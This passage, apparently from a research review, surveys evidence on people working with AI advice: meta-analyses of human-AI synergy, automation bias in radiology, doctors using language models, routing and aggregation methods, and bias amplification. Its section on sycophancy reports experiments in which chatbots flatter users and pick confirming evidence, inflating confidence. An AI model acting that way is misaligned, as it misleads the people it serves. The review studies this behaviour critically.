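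The experiments used different scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. Across 370 comparisons, hybrids beat people alone by 0.64, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.74. But they did worse, by 0.23, than whichever partner, person or machine, was better alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average hybrid would beat about 74% of people working alone but only about 41% of the better partners.

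| Experiments | Hybrid against the better partner (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Deciding between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something open-ended | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person stronger alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Machine stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The estimate for creative tasks comes from only 34 comparisons, and its confidence interval includes zero, but the difference between creative and decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this is because creative work is easier to divide. For example, a person can supply the idea for a picture and leave the routine details to the machine. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three experiments assigned the person and the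 machine separate parts of a task in advance, which is too few to show whether that works better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate relative strength with a study that used the same interface for several tasks, with software that was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the software. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the software, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust a machine.

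Part of the difference follows from the definition of synergy. Any improvement on the person's own score counts as synergy if the person is better than the machine, but if the machine is better, the person has to improve by more than the machine's lead. The software raised the hotel reviewers' score by 14 points and the birdwatchers' by 9, but the hotel reviewers had started 18 points behind the software. In the pooled results, people also gained more from machines that were better than they were (0.74) than from machines that were worse (0.46).

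Generative AI, which produces text and images, has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with such systems. Hybrids beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the machine alone, and in those the hybrids fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20. Hybrids did better when the person and the machine divided the work, though those studies may have differed in other ways.

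Both reviews slightly understate how well hybrids perform against the better partner, because they picked that partner after seeing the scores. When person and machine are about equally good, which one scores higher depends partly on chance, so the hybrid is compared with whichever was luckier. This can't explain why hybrids did much worse than the machine alone in experiments where the machine was far better than the person.

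### Feedback and explanations

People may need practice to learn when a machine is reliable, and most of the experiments gave them little. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice beforehand. Only 10 of the 74 gave participants outcome feedback, the correct answer after each decision.

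In studies that explained the machine's advice but gave no feedback, hybrids did clearly worse than the better partner (g = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11, 148 comparisons). In studies that gave both explanations and feedback, the estimate was 0.30, but it comes from only 24 comparisons and the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so hybrids may have done no better than the better partner. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

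Suppose software names the bird in a photo and highlights the part of the image it relied on, which is sometimes the branch instead of the bird. A user who learns the correct answers will notice that the software is usually wrong when it highlights the branch, and can start rejecting those answers. Without that feedback, the user may find any highlighted picture convincing.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. None of the 74 studies tested the same task with and without feedback, so Berger and colleagues could only compare different studies. The studies with feedback may also have had weaker machines or tasks that suited people better. Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies one at a time, and the direction of the result stayed the same, but an unrecorded feature could still be responsible. On the other hand, most studies reported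 only average accuracy over a whole session, which would hide any improvement towards the end.

### What the participants didn't know

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that many experiments leave out information that people need to use advice well. Of 39 recent studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions with AI, only 10 gave participants enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best answer.

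In one imaginary study, people decide whether to book flights. In a simplified version, participants start with $10 and lose 50 cents whenever they book a flight that turns out to be late or turn down one that is on time. They know that a model correctly predicts whether a flight will be late 80% of the time, but they don't know how often flights are late. Suppose the model is equally accurate for late and punctual flights, and it predicts a delay. If 30% of flights are late, the prediction is right 63% of the time and the participant should not book. If only 10% are late, it is right 31% of the time and the participant should book.

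The participants had no way to work out which warnings to ignore, because the researchers had not told them the delay rate. Following too many false warnings may therefore not mean that they relied too much on the machine.

Hullman and colleagues' criticism undermines claims about why people did badly, but the hybrids in those experiments were still less accurate than the person or the machine alone, whichever was better. Some participants might have used the machines better if they had known how common each outcome was, and an employer could easily provide that figure.

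### Four ways to misuse advice

Berkeley Dietvorst and two colleagues introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In one of their experiments, people used business students' applications to predict how well the students would do. They could then tie their bonus to their own forecasts or to those of a statistical model. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even though it was more accurate than they were.

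Jennifer Logg and two colleagues reported the opposite tendency, "algorithm appreciation", in 2019. Participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw another estimate and could then revise their guess. Everyone saw the same estimate, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Those who believed it came from an algorithm moved their guesses further towards it.

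The two results are compatible. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and the experiment compared its advice with advice from strangers. When people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, their preference for the algorithm weakened.

A third problem is that people cling to their first answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and reoffending. When a machine correctly contradicted someone's first answer, the person adopted its answer only 34% of the time. In one experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with software that was more accurate than 78% of them on one measure. The software did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave its output too little weight, according to a report on the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*.

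The fourth is automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong output when one's own judgement or the evidence was right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from new AI software. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

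| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The difference between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions raised the higher figures. The design was also unusually likely to mislead the radiologists, since ten correct suggestions came before the 30% error rate began. Still, when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right.

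People can therefore trust the same kind of machine too little or too much. A systematic review cited in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that too little trust is more common. Part of the difference may be explained by whether people see the machine's suggestion before or after committing to their own answer, because they need a reason to abandon whichever came first.

Explanations don't reliably protect people from bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. One reason may be that checking an explanation takes effort. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) discusses work by Vasconcelos and colleagues that treats overreliance as a choice. If checking takes more effort than it is likely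 to save, a sensible user won't check. For example, if the machine is wrong once in 20 cases and a mistake wastes ten minutes, skipping the check wastes an average of 30 seconds per case, so a two-minute check isn't worth doing.

### Doctors with language models

Language models can give reasons and answer questions, which might make them easier to work with than software that only gives a verdict. Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024) with 50 doctors, who had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use a language model however they liked, in addition to their usual reference sources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, and that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

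Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried a more structured arrangement with 70 doctors in *From Tool to Teammate*. The doctor and the model each assessed the case, and the model then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Some doctors saw the model's view before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a third experiment, in which 46 dermatology doctors answered 16 questions each. After answering, the doctors saw the answer from a system called CORA and the sources it cited, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own.

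| Arrangement | Doctors alone | Model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor uses the model freely (Goh and colleagues) | 74% | about 90% | 76% |
| Model's view first (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 87% | 85% |
| Doctor's view first (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 87% | 82% |
| Doctor answers, then sees a cited answer (Chanda and colleagues) | 71% | 88% | 83% |

The first three rows are scores for the quality of a doctor's reasoning, and the last is the share of correct answers. None of the arrangements produced synergy, but both structured ones helped doctors much more than free access did. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the gap between the hybrids and the model was small enough to be chance. (The trial's abstract puts the model's own score at 90%.)

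Doctors who saw the model's view first scored 3 points more overall in that trial, but the interval ran from about −2 to 8, so the order made no clear difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, they scored 8.9 points more. Seeing the advice first would be more dangerous with a model that was often wrong. The researchers also noticed signs that when the doctor went first, the doctor's answer influenced the model's analysis, even though the model had instructions to analyse the case before considering that answer.

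In Chanda and colleagues' study, the dermatologists switched in 110 of the 171 cases where they had been wrong and CORA was right, and kept their answer in 31 of the 48 where they had been right and CORA was wrong. Together with the doctors' original scores, these counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 88%. By sticking with their own answers, the doctors avoided 31 of CORA's errors but kept 61 of their own. They therefore did worse than CORA and failed the Human Correction condition from the earlier analysis of clinical studies.

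Citations made the doctors more willing to accept both good and bad advice. When they thought a source supported CORA's answer, they accepted 77% of its useful corrections, compared with 34% when they saw no support. But when CORA was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 8 of 23 cases where a source seemed to support CORA, compared with 23 of 25 where none did. The last two samples are small, and the doctors themselves judged whether a source gave support, so a doctor who already found the answer convincing may have read the source more generously.

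Training doctors to use AI doesn't seem to remove the danger. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that compared doctors who received some wrong recommendations with doctors who received error-free advice. KAUST's announcement of a talk on the research, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), reports that accuracy fell by 14 percentage points when the model was confidently wrong, though it describes the comparison group as doctors without AI.

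### When people can talk to the machine

The strongest evidence of synergy from people using a language model comes from multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed the answers of 667 people, who answered some questions alone and then others in conversation with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. Working alone, people answered 55.5% of questions correctly, GPT-4o 71% and Llama-3.1-8B 39%.

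Talking with GPT-4o improved people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and talking with Llama improved it by an estimated 16. People with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, and Llama, the weaker model, helped people even though they were better than it on average. People also improved on questions that the models couldn't answer alone, so they can't have just copied the models' answers.

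Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to 1,621 people who had received written advice with explanations but couldn't reply to it. On every question that the machine got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. This suggests that conversation helps people notice or repair a machine's mistakes, but the comparison can't prove it because the two datasets involved different people, questions and software. Some of the gain may also have come from people rephrasing a question until the model got it right, which is a real contribution but isn't the same as spotting errors.

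Some people were better at working with a model than others, and more than a third of the variation in this skill was unrelated to how well they solved the problems alone. People who were better at working out what information the model had gained more from using it.

### Making people think first

If people follow machine advice carelessly, one remedy is to slow people down. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) describes "cognitive forcing functions", which add deliberate friction so that users think harder about a machine's output. Zana Buçinca and two colleagues tested three of them in 2021. One made people decide before they saw the advice, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only if they asked. With these designs, people followed wrong advice less often than when they simply received advice with an explanation, but they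 least liked the designs that worked best.

Friction can stop a hurried reader from accepting a wrong suggestion, but it does not address the other error, rejecting a correct one. The knee radiologists in the earlier analysis had already formed an answer and still kept most of their mistakes when the machine was right, so more delay would probably not have helped them.

Another option is to show people the evidence without the machine's verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a series of experiments in which people checked the accuracy of sentences written by AI. They did not rely too much on the machine when they saw only search results and selected passages, but they did when its verdict and confidence were added. The evidence-only version also worked best when the researchers afterwards combined people's ratings with the machine's. Withholding the verdict is similar to the remedy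 for double-counting, because people's ratings then contain less of what the machine already contributes.

### Sending each case to one or the other

A router gives each case either to the person or to the machine, so the person doesn't have to weigh the machine's advice. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this with GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people, on questions about science, long documents, factual claims and deception. They adjusted the stated confidence of both the people and the machine to match their past accuracy, then used the machine's answer when its confidence was high and the people's majority answer when it wasn't.

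The machine alone was right 68.9% of the time, people were right 49.9% of the time, and the best router, which chose between their answers on each question, was right 69.3% of the time. The machine was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect router could not have passed 78%. The router found few of those questions because the machine was often just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

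Xu and colleagues then took the questions on which the machine was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the machine's 37.7%, a difference of less than one question out of the 122 tested. Most of the improvement came on questions the machine had got right, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points. The 5.3-point rise on questions it had got wrong could be due to chance.

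Splitting a question into parts and giving people only the parts the machine was unsure of worked better for some tasks. On the low-confidence questions, it raised people's accuracy by 25 points for long documents and 10 points for factual searches. It did not help people detect deception, perhaps because the parts covered what a conversation was about but left out the signs that someone was lying.

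### Combining independent judgements

In the remaining arrangements, the person and the machine judge each case separately. Berger, Analytis and colleagues tested one in which their answer stands if they agree, and a second person who hasn't seen the machine's answer breaks the tie if they disagree. They simulated this with recorded answers from their ten datasets, which contain more than 41,000 human decisions. The arrangement beat giving people the machine's advice in all ten, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

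The gain comes from how the two methods settle disagreements. In 100 average cases, the machine contradicted the first person and was right in about 21, and contradicted them and was wrong in about 13. Applying the rates that Berger, Analytis and colleagues report gives these numbers of correct decisions:

| Who settles the disagreement | Machine right (21 cases) | Machine wrong (13 cases) | Total correct |
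|---|---|---|---|
| First person, after seeing the advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| Second person, without seeing it | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| Always the machine | 21.0 | 0 | 21.0 |

The second person was worse at rejecting the machine's errors, but agreed with it much more often when it was right. By this rough calculation, the tiebreaker only brings the hybrid up to the machine's own level, though the result varied between datasets. The hybrid also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. A hospital that must keep people in charge may find that worthwhile. However, a fairer test would also add a second person to the usual arrangement.

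A formula can combine the judgements without asking anyone to settle a disagreement. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, a study led from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, used 2,133 written medical cases. Doctors had already given 40,762 ranked lists of possible diagnoses for them. The researchers asked five language models for their own lists, matched different names for the same disease, and gave each diagnosis d a score:

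score(d) = Σ wᵢ / rᵢ(d)

Here rᵢ(d) is the position of diagnosis d on the list from doctor or model i, and wᵢ is a weight based on accuracy in a separate set of cases. Suppose that a doctor with a weight of 1 lists a blood clot in the lung first and pneumonia second. A model with a weight of 1.5 lists pneumonia first, heart failure second and the clot third. Pneumonia scores 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, and the clot scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so pneumonia comes first. If a second doctor also puts the clot first, its score rises to 2.5 and it overtakes pneumonia.

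Adding one doctor improved the results of every model, even though four of the five models were better than the average doctor. Mixed groups did better than groups of only doctors or only models. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list, an individual doctor included it in 30% to 38% of cases. A doctor and a model were less likely to make the same mistake than two models were.

This method suits open-ended questions. If a person and a machine are both wrong on a yes-or-no question, they must give the same answer, so their error looks like agreement. The medical vocabulary that Zöller and colleagues used contains more than 83,000 disorders, so two wrong diagnoses will often differ, while two correct ones match. Correct diagnoses therefore get points from several lists, and most wrong ones get points from only one.

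The models were early ones, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the best of them gained least from adding a doctor. The cases were written summaries, which editors may have chosen partly for their teaching value, so the gains could be smaller with ordinary patients. The doctors never saw the combined list. If a hospital gave it to a doctor as advice, the result would again depend on whether the doctor was willing to give up a wrong first answer.

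## Does machine input correct human biases or add to them?

A hybrid can be more accurate than a person and still be more biased. Suppose a builder underestimates how long jobs will take by 4 days on average, and the errors have a standard deviation of 8 days. The average squared error is 4² + 8² = 80. With a program's help, the builder underestimates by 6 days on average, but the standard deviation falls to 3 days, so the average squared error falls to 6² + 3² = 45. Yet someone who schedules ten jobs in a row from these more accurate forecasts can expect to finish 60 days late instead of 40.

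Most experiments on machine advice report only accuracy, so they can't show whether the machine reduced a bias. Researchers have studied a few biases separately, including base-rate neglect (ignoring how common something is), anchoring (letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it), overconfidence and short-sighted planning.

### Putting the problem in a better form

The gynaecologists who took a positive mammogram to mean an 80% to 90% chance of cancer neglected the base rate. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, argue that nobody can judge whether the mind is capable of Bayesian reasoning without specifying how the information is presented. They recommend natural frequencies, the counts a person would collect by observing cases one by one, like the earlier counts out of 1,000 women.

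Counts make the problem easier because they already include the base rate. Someone given percentages has to multiply each one by the share of women it applies to. The advantage should disappear if the counts come from separate groups, such as 90 out of 100 women with cancer and 90 out of 1,000 without it, because those figures don't show how rare cancer is.

When Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) tested physicians on a version of the mammogram problem, 8% came close to the right answer when given probabilities and 46% when given counts. Counts also helped in the other three diagnostic problems, and *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) extends the finding to harder problems. But more than half of the physicians got the mammogram problem wrong even with counts, and the share of correct answers doesn't show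 whether the wrong ones still tended to be too high.

A hospital's software could easily print such counts on every test report and leave the judgement to the doctor. But it would need the right base rate for each patient. If 10% of the women who come in with a lump have cancer, the same positive result means a 53% chance of cancer, and a report that used the base rate from general screening would falsely reassure them.

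### Teaching people to plan

In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) tried to correct short-sighted planning by computing a good heuristic and training people to use it. In their game, a player moves a spider from the centre of a web to its edge in three steps. Each location hides a gain or loss of up to $4 on the first step, $8 on the second and $48 on the third. Players pay $1 to click on a location and reveal its value, so their clicks show how they plan.

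The researchers treated planning as a series of choices in which the player either reveals another location or stops planning and moves. A computer worked backwards from the end of the game to calculate Q(b, c), the expected earnings after fees if a player who knows b makes click c and then plans perfectly. The best strategy was simple. The player looks at the end points first and, on finding $48, goes there without checking the route. The first two steps can cost at most $12, so this route earns at least $36, which is the most that any route ending in $24 can earn.

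They then built a tutor that measures how much worse each click is than the best one available:

loss = max Q(b, c′) − Q(b, c)

After a bad click, the tutor makes the player wait for a time based on the loss and highlights what the player should have clicked. Other players practised with feedback only on their moves, or with no feedback. Everyone then took a test without help, on a scale where 0 is the score for choosing routes at random and 100 is the best or nearly best possible score.

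| Test | Tutor | Feedback on moves | Practice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same game | 94 | 74 | 77 |
| Longer flight-planning game | 75 | 57 | 58 |
| Flight-planning game a day after training | 81 | 49 | 58 |
| Planning a road trip | 52 | 49 | 44 |

In the first test, players trained by the tutor began with an end point in 98% of games, compared with 66% for players who had only practised. This change accounted for the whole gain, so the training reduced the bias it targeted.

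The benefit carried over well to a similar game but only weakly to the road trip, in which people searched for cheap hotels and had to finish in a city with an airport. On the road trip, the tutor's lead over feedback on moves could be due to chance. Callaway and colleagues expect even less transfer in everyday life, because their participants did the training and the road trip in one session and could guess that the two were related. In a further experiment, people kept using the new strategy where it was not especially useful, so the tutor had replaced one heuristic with another, and people still had to recognise where the new one worked.

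A simpler way to teach people computed strategies is to give them flowcharts. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* reports that this improved people's decisions in three kinds of planning problem. *Leveraging AI to improve human planning in large partially observable environments* (2023) extends the tutor to problems in which people can see only part of the situation. But a computer can calculate the best strategy only if someone can describe the possible outcomes and their probabilities, which is much easier for a game than for a career choice.

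### Learning from a stronger player

Professional Go players have been able to learn from programs stronger than they are since 2016, when AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They compared each move's chance of winning with that of the move the program would have chosen.

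The quality of play in Go had been roughly flat for 66 years and began to rise after 2016 and 2017, Scientific American reports. Players also tried more moves that nobody had recorded before. Such moves had previously been worse than familiar ones on average, but Shin and colleagues found that they became associated with better decisions. The programs may therefore have helped players drop traditional habits that were holding them back.

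This is evidence of better decisions, but it doesn't identify any particular bias that the players lost. It also compares two periods, without a group of professionals who lacked access to the programs. A program graded the moves, so a player who memorised a program's openings would score well without judging unfamiliar positions any better. Go is unusually well suited to learning from a machine because the rules never change and players soon find out who won.

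### How a small bias grows

Machines that learn from people can pass a bias on in a stronger form. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, began by showing 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asking whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time, a bias of 3 percentage points.

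The researchers then trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on these 5,000 answers. On 300 new sets, it answered "sad" 65% of the time. To find out why, they trained the network on other sets of answers too:

| Answers used for training | Share correct | Bias in the answers | Network's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct answers with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
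| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers, slightly more "sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

The noisier the answers, the more the network exaggerated their bias. Suppose 30 of 100 sets are clearly sad, 30 are clearly happy and 40 are doubtful. People answer "sad" 80% of the time for the clearly sad sets, 20% for the clearly happy ones and 57.5% for the doubtful ones, or 24 + 6 + 23 = 53 times in total. A program that matches as many of their answers as possible will give the more common answer for each kind of set, so it will call all the clearly sad and doubtful sets sad, giving that answer 70 times.

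The model of the tutor who predicted exam marks also removed noise, but it kept the tutor's bias at its original size. Turning a slight preference into a yes or a no makes the preference larger. The network trained on people's answers was five times as biased as they were, but it was right 66% of the time, compared with 63% for the people.

In the last stage, 50 new participants judged each set, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Before they saw any of the network's answers, they answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. Their initial answers then became more biased, from 50.7% "sad" in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. This differs from automation bias because people gave these initial answers before seeing the network's answer for that set.

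When people learned from other people, the bias did not grow. Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the network but only 11% of disagreements with a person. Both the answers and their label affected the bias. People who saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person ended up answering "sad" 55.3% of the time, and those who saw human answers labelled as AI ended up at 54.6%.

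An accurate machine had the opposite effect. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right, again answering before they saw the machine's estimate. With a program that was always correct, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With a program that guessed about 25 points too high, their own upward bias rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Their average error hardly changed, at 14.7, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the harm. People also thought the biased program had influenced them less than the accurate one, although its influence was equally strong.

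Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. After looking at these pictures, people chose a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32% beforehand. A group that looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

The experiments were short, and nobody knows how long the effects last. The researchers also did not retrain the network on the more biased answers, so they haven't shown that the bias would keep growing.

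### Language models with human-like biases

Language models learn from human writing and show some of the same biases. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested models on scenarios written by psychologists and found behaviour consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of situations. A model can also avoid one kind of error and make another. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a model called Jev that answered nine trick questions correctly every time, though each was asked 500 times. But when the researchers mentioned the result of a dice roll before asking for a shoplifter's prison sentence, the number shifted Jev's answers in the same direction as it shifts people's.

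Some remedies for human bias also help language models. *CogBias* (2026) cites evidence that natural frequencies reduce base-rate neglect in models, and *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that reasoning reduced anchoring in simulated price negotiations. But models don't always show the same biases as people. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) points to one study in which models tended to choose to keep things as they were and another in which they tended to choose change.

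A model can't correct a person's anchoring bias if the same anchor has biased its own estimate. If a high asking price makes both a buyer and a model value a house £10,000 too high, averaging their valuations leaves the same £10,000 error. The buyer would do better to ask the model for a valuation without mentioning the asking price. But these experiments tested models on their own, so they don't show whether people who consult a model become less prone to anchoring.

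Working with a model may also introduce new biases. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports observations of programmers at work and lists 90 biases that can affect them when they use language models. The list shows where errors might arise, but not whether the programmers' decisions became worse overall.

### Models that agree too readily

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with its users or flatters them too readily. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested the effect of sycophancy on 557 people who had to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but a natural guess is that they go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and how sure they were, and between rounds a chatbot gave them a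 new example.

| How the chatbot chose examples | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% |
| With instructions to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as the one instructed to confirm their guesses. Even people who reason well can become overconfident this way. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to "goes up by two" and 40% to "any even numbers", and that one in ten random sets of even numbers goes up by two. If the chatbot offers 8-10-12, a careful reasoner who assumes it chose at random will multiply the 60-to-40 odds by ten and become 94% sure of the first rule. After another such example, they will be over 99% sure. But the chatbot picked the examples to fit the guess and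 would have given the same ones whichever rule was true, so the chance is still 60%.

Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. If users pick a hypothesis h in proportion to how much they believe it after seeing some data d₀, and the chatbot generates a new example d₁ from the hypothesis they picked, then

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Each user becomes more certain, but the average belief in each hypothesis across many users does not change, so the group gets no closer to the truth.

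Personal disputes are harder to study because nobody can check who was right. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people talk to a chatbot about a real conflict in their own lives. Those given an agreeable chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than those given a less agreeable one, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better. In the 2026 version, published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues report that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

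*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports experiments with 3,285 people on political topics. Short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people more certain of their views and more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence. The extra certainty came from the chatbots' one-sided choice of facts, while their praise mainly made the conversations more enjoyable.

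None of this shows that people would judge better without a chatbot. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared people who decided alone with people who talked to a chatbot before deciding. It covered 1,510 people and 30 tasks, including investing, estimating taxes and updating a probability. All participants first said which way they were leaning. On average, 62% of the chatbot's arguments supported the person's leaning. Even so, talking to it brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the gap between them. Of 249 experts who predicted the result, 82% had expected the gap to widen.

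On tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the arguments and adjusted for the flattery they expected. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, 77% of its arguments supported the person, and the gap no longer narrowed significantly, though it didn't widen either. A gap can narrow without a bias being corrected, because two groups that both estimate too high can move closer together and still be too high on average.

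The studies also differ in what the chatbot could contribute. In the number game it chose all the new evidence, and in the personal disputes it had only one person's account. In many of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, it could supply a fact or a calculation that the person had missed. A model can correct fewer of a user's errors when it depends more on that user for evidence.

It is unclear whether commercial pressure favours flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated a strongly sycophantic chatbot 4.47 out of 5 for respect and an objective one 3.66. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found a more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary version. The researchers also gave the same opening messages to 102 other models, all of which favoured the user's side, but the tendency had not grown since 2024.

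### When the bias shrinks and when it grows

If someone's estimates have a bias of b_H, a machine's have a bias of b_M, and the person moves a share w of the way towards the machine, the new bias is

(1 − w) × b_H + w × b_M

The bias shrinks if the machine leans less in the same direction, or leans slightly the other way. If the machine learned from people and multiplied their bias by k, the formula becomes

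b_H × [1 + w × (k − 1)]

In the face experiment, the network turned a bias of 3 points into 15, so k was 5. Suppose that people move a tenth of the way from their own bias to the network's, and that someone retrains the network on their answers after each round. If k stays at 5, their bias grows from 3 points to 4.2, then 5.9, then 8.2. If the network learns from correct answers instead, k is close to zero and their bias falls to 2.7, then 2.4, then 2.2.

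Whether machine input corrects human biases or adds to them therefore depends most on whether the machine learns from outcomes or from people's opinions. Outcome records can also carry people's biases. For example, breast-screening records omit some of the cancers that radiologists missed. If only opinions are available, the machine should report a probability instead of a verdict. In the example with 100 sets of faces, a program that gave the share of people who would answer "sad" would average 53%, which keeps the bias without enlarging it.

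Chatbot users can influence the outcome by asking for evidence before revealing a guess. Experience may help too, since the people in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings. But users need to record the direction of their errors, as well as the size, to find out whether a tool is correcting a bias. The builder would need to note that the jobs kept finishing late, because the smaller average error would look like success.

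## Do human overrides improve decisions in courts, hospitals and firms?

Human overrides are harder to assess in working life than in a laboratory because the decision itself can determine which cases get a recorded outcome, or "label". Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. If a bail judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court or committed a crime while free. By contrast, a builder who changes a program's forecast finds out whether the change was wise when the job ends.

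Lenders have the same problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made very small loans. When an officer granted a loan that a program would have refused, the company could check the repayment records to see who was right. But if the officer refused a loan that the program would have granted, there was no repayment record, so the company could not tell whether the officer had been too strict.

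Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on courts, that jailed defendants may be more dangerous than released defendants with the same criminal record, because a judge may have noticed a gang tattoo or a lack of remorse that appears nowhere in the data. If researchers assume that the two groups would have behaved alike, an algorithm that would release the jailed defendants will then look safer than it is.

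### Borrowing outcomes from lenient judges

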